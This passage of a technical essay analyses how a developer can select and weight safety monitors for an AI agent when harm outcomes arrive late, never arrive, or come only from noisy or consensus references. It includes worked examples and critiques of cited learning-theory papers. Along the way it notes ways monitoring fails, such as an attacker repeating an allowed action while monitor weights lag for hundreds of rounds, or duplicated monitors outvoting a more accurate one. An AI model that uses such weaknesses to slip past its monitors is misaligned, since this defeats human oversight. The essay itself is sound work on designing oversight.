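A delay of $d$ rounds therefore multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt{d+1}$. With 8 monitors, 10,000 actions and a delay of 500 rounds, the bound rises from 102 to about 2,280, and each copy has only about 20 rounds to learn from. The agent would have to take about 5 million actions to bring the bound back to 0.01 per action. For 12 model releases and 8 evaluations, a delay of two releases raises the bound from 3.5 to 6.1 wrong decisions, which is more than the 6 expected from tossing a coin.

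Keeping 501 copies that never share evidence is wasteful if the losses are random. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in random ones. When losses are random, the outcomes still to come resemble those that have already arrived, so the learner mainly starts late. But an adversary can change what happens during the wait. If an attacker finds an action that the favoured monitor allows, the weights won't respond for 500 rounds, however often the attacker repeats it.

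When delays vary, as they often do, regret depends more on their total than on the longest one. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits regret into a part that doesn't depend on delay and a part that grows like $\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}}$, where $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the delays. With 10,000 outcomes, $\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}}$ is about 2,236 if every outcome takes 500 rounds to arrive, but about 224 if only 1% do and the rest arrive immediately.

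However, monitors of harm may not benefit much from this, because a harmless action usually produces no signal. The developer has to set a deadline, such as 500 rounds, and count an action as harmless if no harm has appeared by then. Nearly all actions are harmless, so nearly all outcomes take the full 500 rounds unless someone can confirm sooner that nothing went wrong. A shorter deadline reduces the delay but misclassifies actions whose harm appears later. If a monitor in shadow mode correctly flagged such an action, it would be scored as raising a false alarm, and the monitors that allowed the action would receive no penalty.

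### Delays without an upper limit

The bound for late outcomes is sublinear only if the delay grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that without such a limit on the delay, no learner can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero, a property the paper calls *consistency*. The paper is about predicting the results of computations that are too large to run, but its counterexample also applies to monitors.

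Suppose an agent starts using one new kind of action after another. For each kind, a fair coin toss decides whether all its actions are harmful or all are harmless. The first kind occurs once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on. The developer learns whether a kind is harmful only after its last occurrence. Three monitors give risk scores between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the score and the true outcome. The first monitor always gives 0.5, the second always gives 1, and the third always gives 0.

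Nobody has any information about the current kind of action, so the best possible score is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1/4 per action. By the time each kind ends, it makes up more than nine tenths of all the actions so far. One of the two extreme monitors has been right about every action of that kind, so its average loss over all actions is at most 1/10. The cautious monitor's regret at the end of each kind is therefore at least 15% of the number of rounds, however long the agent runs.

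Other learners have the same problem. To keep regret low against both extreme monitors, a learner would have to lean towards the correct outcome for every new kind, which means guessing every coin toss correctly. Sooner or later it guesses wrong, and its regret is again at least 15% of the number of rounds. Regret is a poor measure of skill here because the best monitor in hindsight is only the one that guessed the last coin toss correctly, and the monitor with the best possible scores has high regret.

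Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters on sparse subsequences of their predictions, spaced widely enough that each outcome is known before the next prediction in the subsequence. In the example, this means about one prediction per kind of action. On these predictions, the extreme monitors have an average loss of 1/2 and the cautious one 1/4, so EvOp selects the cautious one. EvOp eventually performs as well as any forecaster whose predictions are the best possible given the available information, provided that every outcome eventually arrives. If the pool contains no such forecaster, there is no guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues do not consider EvOp practical, and their bounds on how long it takes to reach this performance are very weak.

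Counting independent cases is still useful to a developer. If one flaw lets through 1,000 similar actions before the first outcome arrives, those actions are closer to one piece of evidence about the monitors than to 1,000. In the coin-toss example, 10,000 actions would contain only four completed kinds, and so only four comparisons between the monitors.

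## Comparing candidates by their disagreements

A developer who never learns the true outcomes can still see how often two monitors disagree. With one further assumption, the disagreement rate can be enough to choose between them. *Sequential Learning without Feedback* (Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama, 2016) works out such an assumption for medical diagnosis and airport security, where staff run inexpensive tests before expensive ones and often never learn whether a result was correct. The problem's original name was *unsupervised sensor selection*, and some later papers call it *unsupervised sequential selection*.

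For monitors, the setting is a cascade in which the learner follows the verdict of the last monitor it runs. The developer knows the cost $C_i$ of running monitors 1 to $i$, in the same units as the loss. A miss and a false alarm each count as a loss of 1, and monitor $i$ has an unknown error rate $\gamma_i$. The best monitor has the lowest $C_i+\gamma_i$. Hanawal and colleagues assume that error rates fall along the cascade by unknown amounts and that cases are random, which excludes attackers who adapt.

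### Why verdicts alone are not enough

Suppose that monitor A is first in the cascade, that running monitor B as well costs an extra 0.05 per action, and that the two disagree on 10% of actions. If B is right every time they disagree, its error rate is 0.10 lower than A's, and B is worth running. If B is right in only six of every ten disagreements and A is right in the other four, B's error rate is only 0.02 lower, and A alone is the better choice. The monitors' verdicts can be identical in both cases, because only the true outcomes differ.

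A learner that sees only verdicts has to behave the same way in both worlds. Following A gives a regret of 0.05 per action in the first world, and following B gives a regret of 0.03 per action in the second. The best compromise is to follow B on 62.5% of actions, which gives a regret of about 188 over 10,000 actions in either world. More data doesn't help, so regret grows linearly with the number of actions.

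Hanawal and colleagues show more generally that a learner can have sublinear regret on every problem in a class only if the distribution of verdicts determines a best monitor for each problem. So some assumption has to rule out one of the two worlds above.

### The disagreement identity

Let $i$ be an earlier monitor and $j$ a later one. On a share $a$ of actions only $j$ is right, on a share $b$ only $i$ is right, and on a share $w$ both are wrong. The error rates are then $\gamma_i=a+w$ and $\gamma_j=b+w$. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the monitors disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so their disagreement rate is $D_{ij}=a+b$. Subtracting one error rate from the other gives

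$$\gamma_i-\gamma_j=a-b=D_{ij}-2b.$$

The accuracy gained by adding the later monitor is $D_{ij} - 2b$, where $D_{ij}$ is the disagreement rate and $b$ is the probability that the later monitor is wrong and the earlier one is right. The developer can measure $D_{ij}$ but not $b$. Since $b$ can't be negative, the gain is at most $D_{ij}$.

The share $w$ cancels out, so if both monitors are wrong about the same tenth of all actions, their disagreements don't reveal it. The method may therefore select the better of two bad monitors. The identity fails if there is a third verdict, such as "escalate", because two monitors could then disagree and both be wrong.

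### Strong and weak dominance

The simplest assumption is *strong dominance*: whenever a monitor is right, every later monitor is also right. Then $b=0$, and the disagreement rate equals the gain in accuracy. Hanawal and colleagues note that this occurs in error-correcting codes, where each decoding stage fixes errors left by the previous stage.

*Weak dominance* allows later monitors to make new errors. If $i^*$ is the best monitor, it requires that

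$$C_j-C_{i^*}>D_{i^*j}\qquad\text{for every later monitor }j.$$

The condition means that each monitor after the best one is too expensive to be worth running, even if it were right in every disagreement. It does not restrict earlier monitors, and it holds automatically if the last monitor is the best. Strong dominance implies the condition, except when there are exact ties in total cost.

The selection rule follows from this condition. Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra (2020), in *Thompson Sampling for Unsupervised Sequential Selection*, give it in a compact form:

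1. Start with the cheapest monitor.
2. Stop at the current monitor $i$ if $C_j-C_i>D_{ij}$ for every later monitor $j$.
3. Otherwise, move to the next monitor. If no monitor meets the condition, use the last one.

Under weak dominance, the best monitor meets the condition in step 2. No earlier monitor $j$ meets it, because the best monitor's gain in accuracy over $j$ is at least as large as its extra running cost, and the rate at which the two disagree is at least as large as that gain. The rule therefore stops at the best monitor.

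Without weak dominance, the rule can still err, but only by continuing to a later monitor that isn't worth the extra cost. It treats every disagreement as an error by the earlier monitor, which is the most favourable assumption for the later one. So if it stops, none of the later monitors could have been worth the extra cost, whatever the true outcomes were.

### An example with two monitors

Suppose A has an error rate of 0.20, B has an error rate of 0.12, and they disagree on 10% of actions. The identity gives $0.08=0.10-2b$, so $b=0.01$. The actions divide as follows:

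| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| **A wrong** | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The developer sees only that the two monitors disagree on 0.10 of the actions. The next table shows what the rule does at three running costs for B, with A's running cost set to zero.

| Extra cost of running B | Total for A | Total for B | Best monitor | Rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | B | B |
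| 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 | A | B |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.24 | A | A |

The rule is wrong at a price of 0.09 because 0.09 is above the accuracy B adds (0.08) but below the disagreement rate (0.10). Weak dominance fails when the price is in this interval, which is always $2b$ wide. With two monitors, this width also limits the rule's regret to $2b$ per action, or 0.02 here. At a price of 0.09, the regret is 0.01 per action, or 100 over 10,000 actions.

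### In what sense weak dominance is maximal

Hanawal and colleagues prove that weak dominance is essentially a *maximal* condition: no learner can succeed on every problem that satisfies it and also on others that don't. The case of 0.09 shows why. A second world could have the same verdicts, but with B right in all the disagreements. B would then be the best monitor, and weak dominance would hold because B is last. A learner that succeeds whenever weak dominance holds must therefore choose B given these verdicts, so it fails in the original world, where A is best.

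A condition can be maximal without being the only useful one. A learner that always follows A has no regret in any world where A is best, including the original one at 0.09. Assuming that the cheapest monitor is best therefore also makes learning possible, though trivially. A developer with good reason to doubt an expensive monitor might find this assumption more plausible than weak dominance. The developer can't use the verdicts to decide between the two assumptions, because whenever the rule continues to B, the same verdicts are possible whether or not weak dominance holds.

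### Evidence from medical tests

Testing whether dominance is realistic requires data with known outcomes. Hanawal and colleagues used two public medical datasets, one on diabetes and one on heart disease. For each, they trained one classifier on inexpensive information, such as the patient's history, and another on all the information available. The first three rows below are their results, and the last two follow from the identity.

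| | Diabetes (768 patients) | Heart disease (297 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the first classifier | 0.32 | 0.305 |
| Error rate of the second classifier | 0.23 | 0.169 |
| Second wrong where the first is right | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| Accuracy added by the second | 0.09 | 0.136 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.22 | 0.238 |

Hanawal and colleagues consider the values in the third row small enough to show that strong dominance holds approximately. This is generous, since the error in the estimated accuracy gain is twice the value in that row. On the diabetes data, the disagreement rate is more than double the accuracy that the second classifier adds, so the rule would choose wrongly at any extra cost between 0.09 and 0.22. On the heart data, the range is 0.136 to 0.238. Whether weak dominance holds therefore depends on the tests' costs as well as on the tests themselves.

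These classifiers were also unusually good candidates for dominance, because the second used everything the first did and more. Two safety monitors from different developers may use entirely different information.

Verma and colleagues ran their learner on the same two datasets, with three classifiers for each and five sets of running costs. Regret was sublinear for the four sets where weak dominance held and linear for the fifth, where it failed. In the fifth set for diabetes, the first classifier had an error rate of 0.310 and a cost of 0.05, while the second had an error rate of 0.233 and a cost of 0.146. The sums of error rate and cost are 0.360 and 0.379, so the first classifier is best, but the rule moves on to the second. That adds about 0.019 to the regret in every round, or about 190 over 10,000 rounds.

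The experiments confirm that the condition separates success from failure. They give little evidence of how often real tests would meet it, because the researchers chose the costs. In the two diabetes settings where the first classifier was best and weak dominance held, the second classifier's cost was at least 0.23 higher than the first's, about three times the accuracy it added.

Hanawal and colleagues compared their learner with one that received feedback on whether each verdict it saw was correct. The learner with feedback had lower regret on both datasets, but only by a constant factor.

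### Learning the disagreement rates

The learner has to estimate the disagreement rates that the rule needs, but as in any cascade, it learns nothing about B when it stops at A. Hanawal and colleagues gave a learner with a proven guarantee under strong dominance, but only a heuristic under weak dominance.

*Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and colleagues, 2019) presents USS-UCB, a learner for the weaker condition. It adds an allowance of $\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ to each estimated disagreement rate, where $t$ is the current round and $n$ is the number of rounds in which both monitors ran. It then applies both the selection rule and a matching check against earlier monitors to these raised estimates. The allowance is large while $n$ is small, so the learner keeps running the expensive monitors until it has good estimates. Subtracting the allowance instead could leave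 the learner stuck at a cheap monitor after an unlucky start, because it would never collect the data that could correct its estimate.

For $N$ monitors, the paper gives a regret bound of $3(3N\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ under weak dominance and $4\sqrt{NT\ln T}$ under strong dominance. These are the growth rates of hard and easy partial-monitoring games, respectively. The constants are large, so with two monitors and 10,000 actions the bounds are about 5,300 and 1,700. In the example with a price of 0.12, running B on every action gives a regret of 400.

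### Is the worst case linear?

The $T^{2/3}$ bound seems to contradict a theorem in the 2016 paper that worst-case regret under weak dominance grows linearly. The proof of that theorem uses two worlds in which the second test has an extra cost of 1/4. In the first world, the tests disagree on 1/4 of cases and are equally accurate, so the first test is better by 1/4. In the second world, they disagree on $1/4+\varepsilon$ of cases, and the second test is better by $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, no learner can tell the two worlds apart.

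Verma and colleagues attribute the conflict to a flaw in the original definition, which allowed the extra cost to equal the disagreement rate, as it does in the first world. Their definition requires the extra cost to be strictly greater. But this change can't resolve the conflict by itself, because a world with a disagreement rate just under 1/4 still satisfies the stricter definition and is practically indistinguishable from the first world over any fixed number of rounds.

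The conflict disappears once we consider what each mistake costs. Wrongly choosing the second test in the first world costs 1/4 per round, but wrongly choosing the first test in the second world costs only $\varepsilon$. A learner that can't tell the worlds apart should therefore lean towards the cheaper test:

1. It runs both tests for the first $m$ rounds, which gives an estimate of the disagreement rate that is accurate to within some margin $r$.
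2. It then stays with the first test unless the estimate exceeds the extra cost by more than $r$.

If the true disagreement rate is at most the extra cost, the learner stays with the first test, which is correct. If the rate is higher, weak dominance implies that the second test is best. The learner can then wrongly stay with the first test only if the disagreement rate exceeds the extra cost by at most $2r$. By the identity, this mistake adds at most $2r$ to regret per round. Since $r$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, total regret is of order $m+T/\sqrt m$, ignoring logarithms. Choosing the best $m$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, as with paid audits.

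The same argument works for longer cascades, even if the extra cost is allowed to equal the disagreement rate. The linear lower bound is therefore wrong, and $T^{2/3}$ is the right worst-case rate. The two worlds from 2016 show that no learner can improve on it. With $\varepsilon$ around $T^{-1/3}$, telling the worlds apart takes about $T^{2/3}$ runs of the second test, and failing to tell them apart adds regret of about $T^{2/3}$.

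USS-UCB doesn't always achieve this rate, because it leans towards the expensive test. The proof of its bound assumes that $T$ is large enough for the margin by which weak dominance holds. In the example with a price of 0.12, the extra cost exceeds the disagreement rate by 0.02. After 10,000 rounds, USS-UCB's allowance is still 0.03, so it would still run B in almost every round, and its regret would be close to 400. A learner that ran both monitors for 900 rounds would estimate the disagreement rate with a standard error of 0.01. If it then leaned towards A, its regret would be about 36.

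### Thompson sampling and context

Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra replaced the allowance with *Thompson sampling*, a method that chooses randomly according to how plausible each option is. Their learner, USS-TS, keeps a probability distribution over each disagreement rate, based on how often the two monitors have agreed and disagreed so far. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution and applies the selection rule to these values. The values drawn for uncertain rates vary widely, so the learner occasionally runs expensive monitors without needing a separate rule for exploration.

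After 900 comparisons in the example, the draws would mostly lie between 0.08 and 0.12, so at a price of 0.12 the learner would nearly always stop at A. USS-UCB's allowance is then about 0.09, so it would keep running B. This difference may explain why USS-TS had lower regret than both USS-UCB and the 2016 heuristic on the two medical datasets. The proven bounds for USS-TS have the same growth rates as those for USS-UCB, but they also assume that if the sampled rates in a round favour one monitor over a second, and the second over a third, they favour the first over the third.

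All these learners look for a single best monitor, though the best one may depend on the kind of action. Suppose A and B disagree on 2% of file edits and 26% of shell commands, and a third of all actions are shell commands. The overall disagreement rate is then 10%, which is below B's extra cost of 0.12, so the rule never uses B. If the rule were applied to each kind of action separately, it would use B only for shell commands.

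*Contextual* versions generalise this to any numerical description $x$ of the case. Hanawal and colleagues sketched one in 2016, and *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sequential Selection with Contextual Information* (2020) develops the idea. They model the disagreement rate with logistic regression,

$$\ln\frac{D_{ij}(x)}{1-D_{ij}(x)}=\theta_{ij}\cdot x,$$

where the learner estimates the vector $\theta_{ij}$ from past verdicts. It can then predict disagreement for a combination of features that it has never seen. *Synopsis* (2022), which summarises this line of work, calls the matching assumption *contextual weak dominance*. The assumption is more demanding than the original, because the extra cost has to exceed the disagreement rate in each context and not just on average. In the example, B is worth running on shell commands only if it is right in enough of those disagreements, and the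 verdicts can't show whether it is.

### When the expensive monitor is not the more accurate one

A safety monitor's price is a poor guide to its accuracy. A large language model that reads an agent's whole history costs more than a simple filter, but perhaps nobody has verified that it makes fewer errors. Verma and colleagues show that the accuracy order isn't needed, because the identity doesn't depend on that order and weak dominance still ensures that the rule finds the best monitor.

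However, weak dominance is less likely to hold when the order is unknown. One of the paper's synthetic problems has three classifiers with error rates of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 and costs of 0.20, 0.36 and 0.40. The last classifier is best, so weak dominance holds automatically. The researchers then swapped the last two classifiers but left the costs in place. The second classifier is now best, with an error rate of 0.05 and a cost of 0.36, for a total of 0.41. The third has an error rate of 0.10 and costs 0.04 more. Because their error rates differ by 0.05, the two must disagree on at least 5% of cases. This exceeds the extra cost of 0.04, so weak dominance fails. The rule therefore moves on to the third classifier, which costs more and makes twice as many errors.

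The rule can therefore choose an expensive monitor because it disagrees often, whether or not it is right. If A never made an error and B flagged 5% of actions at random, the rule would still choose B at any extra cost up to 0.05 per action.

### Unequal losses and rare harm

All these papers count misses and false alarms as equally bad. The identity can be adapted to unequal losses, because the developer can see which monitor raised the flag in each disagreement. Suppose that a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of $f$. Let $v$ be the share of actions that only the later monitor flags, and $u$ the share that only the earlier one flags. If the later monitor were right in every disagreement, the earlier one would lose 1 on each action in $v$ and $f$ on each action in $u$, or $v+fu$ per action on average. Each disagreement in which the later monitor is wrong reduces its advantage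 by $1+f$, because one monitor's miss turns into the other's false alarm or the reverse. If $\bar\ell_i$ and $\bar\ell_j$ are the average losses per action, then

$$\bar\ell_i-\bar\ell_j=v+fu-(1+f)\,b.$$

With $f=1$, this is the original identity. The selection rule works as before, with the weighted rate $v+fu$ in place of the disagreement rate.

When harm is rare, this weighted rate can be far above what the later monitor is worth. In the running example, let B be the best monitor, with its loss of 3. Let A be a cheaper monitor that misses 6 harmful actions instead of 2 and raises just as many false alarms (100), for a loss of 7. B catches everything that A catches, and they share 40 of their false alarms. Their disagreements over the 10,000 actions are then:

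| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Only B flags** | 4 | 60 |
| **Only A flags** | 0 | 60 |

Of the 124 disagreements, 120 concern harmless actions. B reduces the loss by 4, so it is worth running if its extra cost over the whole run is less than 4. But the weighted count of disagreements is $64+0.01\times60=64.6$, so the rule would select B at any extra cost up to 64.6, about 16 times what B is worth. At an extra cost of 30, the rule would select B for a total of 33, even though A's total is 7 and never flagging anything gives 10.

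Weak dominance fails at every price between 4 and 64.6 because most of the flags that only B raises are false alarms. Any monitor of rare harm is likely to have this problem. Even one that catches every harmful action will often raise more false alarms than there are harmful actions, and the rule counts each false alarm that another monitor doesn't share as a possible catch.

The calculation is more useful for ruling monitors out. If B cost more than 64.6 extra to run, the developer could drop it without knowing any of the true outcomes. A limit on the number of harmful actions makes this threshold much lower. If the developer had separate evidence that at most 10 of the actions were harmful, B could have caught at most 10 that A missed, so it could reduce the loss by at most $10-0.01\times54+0.01\times60\approx10.1$.

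Between 4 and 10.1, the verdicts are still not enough to choose a candidate. Auditing the 124 disputed actions would settle the choice, if investigators can find out what those actions did.

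## Scoring candidates against a consensus or noisy reference

If investigators can't find out what the disputed actions did, the developer can score the monitors against a *reference answer*, an imperfect substitute for the true outcome. It could be a quick human review, another language model's judgement or the majority verdict of the candidates. The learner runs Hedge as usual and computes each loss as if the reference were the true outcome. Occasional errors in the reference do limited damage, but the main danger is that the candidates make the same errors as the reference.

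### When agreement rewards conformity

Suppose that monitors A and B are each right on 80% of actions, and that C is right on 95%, with errors independent of theirs. If A and B are copies of the same monitor, they always outvote C. A and B therefore agree with the majority verdict every time, while C agrees with it only when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of actions.

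Hedge therefore shifts its weight to the copies. At the learning rate for 10,000 rounds, C's weight is about 0.1% of either copy's after 1,000 actions. From then on the learner is wrong on about 20% of actions instead of 5%, so its regret grows by 0.15 a round, or about 1,500 over the run. The developer sees no sign of trouble, because the learner nearly always agrees with the majority. In *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, Liu and Helmbold (2019) also warn that a check against the majority picks out the experts who agree with the majority most often, who may not be the best.

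Leaving a monitor's own vote out of the reference it is scored against doesn't help here. A's average agreement with the other two monitors is 88.5% (100% with B and 77% with C), while C's is only 77%, since it agrees with each of them on 77% of actions.

The result is different if A and B have the same accuracy but make independent errors:

| | A and B are copies | All three are independent |
|---|---|---|
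| Majority is right | 80% | 94.4% |
| A agrees with the majority | 100% | 84% |
| C agrees with the majority | 77% | 93% |

With independent errors, plain agreement favours the best monitor.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Now suppose that the reference comes from outside the pool and is wrong on any action with probability $e<1/2$, independently of the candidates' verdicts. Let $\ell(v,y)$ be the loss of verdict $v$ when the true outcome is $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and let $\hat y$ be the reference. The expected losses against the reference and against its opposite are

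$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(v,\hat y)]=(1-e)\,\ell(v,y)+e\,\ell(v,1-y),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(v,1-\hat y)]=(1-e)\,\ell(v,1-y)+e\,\ell(v,y).$$

Multiplying the first line by $1-e$ and the second by $e$, then subtracting, cancels the terms with the wrong outcome and leaves $\left((1-e)^2-e^2\right)\ell(v,y)=(1-2e)\,\ell(v,y)$. The *corrected loss*

$$\tilde\ell(v,\hat y)=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(v,\hat y)-e\,\ell(v,1-\hat y)}{1-2e}$$

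therefore equals the true loss on average. Liu and Helmbold credit this type of correction to Natarajan and colleagues' 2013 work on learning from noisy labels.

If the reference is wrong 20% of the time ($e=0.2$) and every error counts as 1, a monitor gets a corrected loss of $-0.2/0.6=-1/3$ when it agrees with the reference and $0.8/0.6=4/3$ when it disagrees. A monitor that is right agrees with the reference 80% of the time, so its corrected loss averages $0.8\times(-1/3)+0.2\times4/3=0$, which is its true loss. A monitor that is wrong agrees only 20% of the time, so its corrected loss averages $0.2\times(-1/3)+0.8\times4/3=1$, which is also its true loss.

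The correction adds noise. The two possible corrected values are $1/(1-2e)$ apart, so the variance for a given action is $e(1-e)/(1-2e)^2$, and Hedge's regret bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$. The bounds below are for 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, and assume that errors are drawn independently each round and that nobody can exploit them.

| Error rate $e$ | Corrected loss if the monitor agrees | Corrected loss if it disagrees | Variance | Bound on expected regret |
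|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 170 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 3 | 6 | 510 |
| 0.45 | −4.5 | 5.5 | 25 | 1,020 |
| 0.49 | −24.5 | 25.5 | 625 | 5,100 |

When every error counts as 1, the corrected loss is the disagreement with the reference minus $e$, all divided by $1-2e$, so the correction changes the scale of the losses but not the ranking of the candidates.

### Noisy references and rare harm

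The correction does change the ranking when a miss adds far more loss than a false alarm. In the running example, a reference that is wrong on 20% of actions would label about 2,000 harmless actions as harmful. Without the correction, the learner would count a miss each time a monitor allowed one of them. The apparent loss would be about 2,006 for never flagging, about 1,980 for the best monitor and only 80 for flagging everything. On average, the correction restores the true losses of 10, 3 and 99.9, respectively.

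A single run can still rank the monitors incorrectly. The best monitor and the one that never flags anything differ on only 108 actions. The difference between their corrected losses averages 7, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the monitor that never flags anything has the lower corrected loss in roughly one run in six.

Most of that noise comes from the reference's false alarms. Suppose that it wrongly labels harmless actions as harmful at rate $e_0$ and harmful actions as harmless at rate $e_1$. The corrected loss becomes

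$$\tilde\ell(v,1)=\frac{(1-e_0)\,\ell(v,1)-e_1\,\ell(v,0)}{1-e_0-e_1},\qquad \tilde\ell(v,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)\,\ell(v,0)-e_0\,\ell(v,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

If the reference still misses 20% of harmful actions but raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless ones, the standard deviation falls from 7 to 1.9. A reference with few false alarms is more useful for scoring monitors of rare harm than one that catches every harmful action.

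### Peer prediction

Liu and Helmbold ask when a reference built from the candidates' own verdicts can replace the true outcomes entirely. In their setting, each candidate gives a probability that the action is harmful, and its loss is the squared difference between that probability and the true outcome. The reference could be the majority verdict after rounding each probability to 0 or 1.

A noisy reference makes squared loss reward timid forecasts. Suppose that an action is certainly harmful and $e=0.2$. Against the reference, a monitor that answers 1 has an expected loss of 0.20, and a monitor that answers 0.8 has only 0.16. Liu and Helmbold's *peer score* adds a term that removes this advantage:

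$$s(p,\hat y)=(p-\hat y)^2+2e\,p(1-p).$$

The timid monitor's score rises to 0.224, while the confident one's stays at 0.20. In general, the expected peer score is $e$ plus $(1-2e)$ times the true loss, so subtracting $e$ and dividing by $1-2e$ gives the corrected loss again.

Liu and Helmbold stress that their scores adjust for bias in the majority opinion instead of treating it as the truth. For monitors that only flag or allow, however, $p$ is 0 or 1, so the added term is zero and the peer score is just disagreement with the reference. The two copies would still beat C. Any protection against conformity comes from the assumption that the reference errs at a fixed rate whatever the candidate's verdict.

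The method extends to other losses through a condition on how the two scores relate. A loss is *calibrated* by a function $f$ if a forecaster who answers $p'$ when the true probability is $p$ loses $f(p',p)\ge0$ more, on average, than one who answers $p$. For squared loss, $f(p',p)=(p'-p)^2$. The peer score needs a similar function $g$, and a small shortfall in $g$ has to guarantee a small shortfall in $f$. Formally, there must be an increasing, convex function $\psi$ with $\psi(0)=0$ such that, in every round,

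$$f(\text{learner})-f(\text{best})\le\psi^{-1}\big(g(\text{learner})-g(\text{best})\big).$$

For squared loss and a reference with error rate $e$, $\psi^{-1}(x)=x/(1-2e)$.

Under this condition, any online algorithm with low regret on the peer scores also has low regret on the true losses that nobody sees. If $B$ is the algorithm's regret bound on the peer scores, then with probability at least $1-4\delta$

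$$R_T\le T\,\psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{B+2\sigma\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)}}{T}\right)+4\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)},$$

where $\sigma$ limits how far one round's peer score can stray from its expected value. The proof uses concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sum of random terms can drift from its expected value. They show that the total peer scores stay close to their expectations, $\psi$ converts the result into true losses, and the same inequalities apply to those.

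The bound grows like $\sqrt T$, but its constants are large. With 8 monitors, 10,000 actions, $e=0.2$ and 95% confidence, it is about 5,800, which is more than the 2,500 that a monitor would lose by always answering 0.5. The corrected loss gives a bound of 170 under the same assumptions, but only on expected regret.

Liu and Helmbold also say in their introduction that the analysis needs at least a small gap between the best and second-best candidates' peer scores. They don't state this assumption in the main theorem, and they list removing or weakening it as future work. A near tie should matter little for ordinary regret, since choosing the runner-up adds little loss. The paper reports no experiments.

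### Estimating the reference's error rate

The developer rarely knows $e$, but can estimate it if random audits reveal some true outcomes. The estimate is the share of audited actions on which the reference was wrong. (Liu and Helmbold's printed formula counts the cases where the reference was right, which would estimate $1-e$.) With 500 audits and a true rate of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.018. Liu and Helmbold argue that estimating $e$ is a better use of scarce audits than scoring the candidates directly, because it requires estimating one number instead of $N$.

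However, when harm is rare, the correction needs two numbers, the reference's miss rate and its false alarm rate. Random audits find too few harmful actions to estimate the miss rate. Liu and Helmbold suggest making the two rates equal by reversing the outcome, the reference and the candidates' answers in a random half of the rounds. But reversing both the answer and the reference doesn't change the distance between them, so every peer score stays the same and the method can't correct anything.

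They also show how to estimate the error rate from verdicts alone. The developer splits the candidates at random into two groups and takes a majority verdict in each. Let $q$ be the share of harmful actions, $e_A$ and $e_B$ the error rates of the two majorities, $c_A$ and $c_B$ the shares of actions that each one flags, and $c_{AB}$ the share that both flag. If the two majorities err independently once the true outcome is fixed, then

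$$c_A=(1-q)e_A+q(1-e_A),\qquad c_B=(1-q)e_B+q(1-e_B),$$

$$c_{AB}=(1-q)e_Ae_B+q(1-e_A)(1-e_B).$$

The developer can measure the left-hand sides and solve for the three unknowns. If one group flags 34% of actions, the other flags 38%, and both flag 23%, one solution is $q=0.3$, $e_A=0.1$ and $e_B=0.2$. A mirror-image solution has $q=0.7$, $e_A=0.9$ and $e_B=0.8$, which Liu and Helmbold rule out by assuming that both majorities are right more than half the time.

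The equations fail in three situations that a developer could easily meet:

- If half of the actions are harmful, $c_A$ and $c_B$ equal 0.5 whatever the error rates are, so the equations can't separate $e_A$ from $e_B$. A footnote in the paper claims the opposite.
- If misses and false alarms have different rates, a single error rate hides the difference. In the running example, two majorities that missed 20% of harmful actions and flagged 1% of harmless ones would both get an estimated error rate of about 1%.
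- If both groups make the same errors, their agreement looks like accuracy. Two identical majorities would get an estimated error rate of exactly zero.

### References that are better on some actions than on others

A majority vote of monitors may be reliable on file edits but poor on deliberately obscure code, so the reference's error rate can change from round to round. If that rate is $e_t$ in round $t$, a candidate's error in that round raises its expected disagreement with the reference by $1-2e_t$. Errors therefore count for less where the reference is poor, and a monitor that is unusually good on hard cases gets too little credit. When $e_t$ is above 1/2, the learner rewards candidates for being wrong.

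As long as $e_t$ stays below one half, the damage is limited. If it varies between 0.1 and 0.3, the weights $1-2e_t$ lie between 0.4 and 0.8. With 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, Hedge's ordinary bound on the weighted losses then implies that the learner's expected loss is at most twice the best candidate's loss, plus $102/0.4\approx255$.

Liu and Helmbold try to even out the error rates by reversing the reference at random with probability $r$, which brings all the rates closer to one half and so to each other. But each weight becomes $(1-2r)(1-2e_t)$, so all the weights shrink by the same factor, and the reversals add noise without changing which candidate looks best. Their theorem for this case bounds regret by a sublinear term plus more than four times the best candidate's loss. If the best monitor were wrong on 5% of actions, this bound would allow a regret of over 0.20 per action.

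### Selecting labelers

An earlier method, from *An Online Learning Approach to Improving the Quality of Crowd-Sourcing* (Liu and Liu, 2017), also compares people with a crowd, but it chooses a group of them. A company pays people to label a large dataset and doesn't know how accurate each of them is. For every item, the learner selects a group of labelers and takes their majority vote. The learner never receives the correct label, so it estimates each labeler's quality by comparing their labels with the crowd's.

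The regret relative to always using the best set of labelers is of order $\log^2T$. Ignoring constants, $\log^2T$ is about 85 for 10,000 rounds and 191 for a million, while $\sqrt T$ is 100 and 1,000. Liu and Liu also prove a lower bound that grows only slightly faster than $\log T$, and they modify their algorithm to match it.

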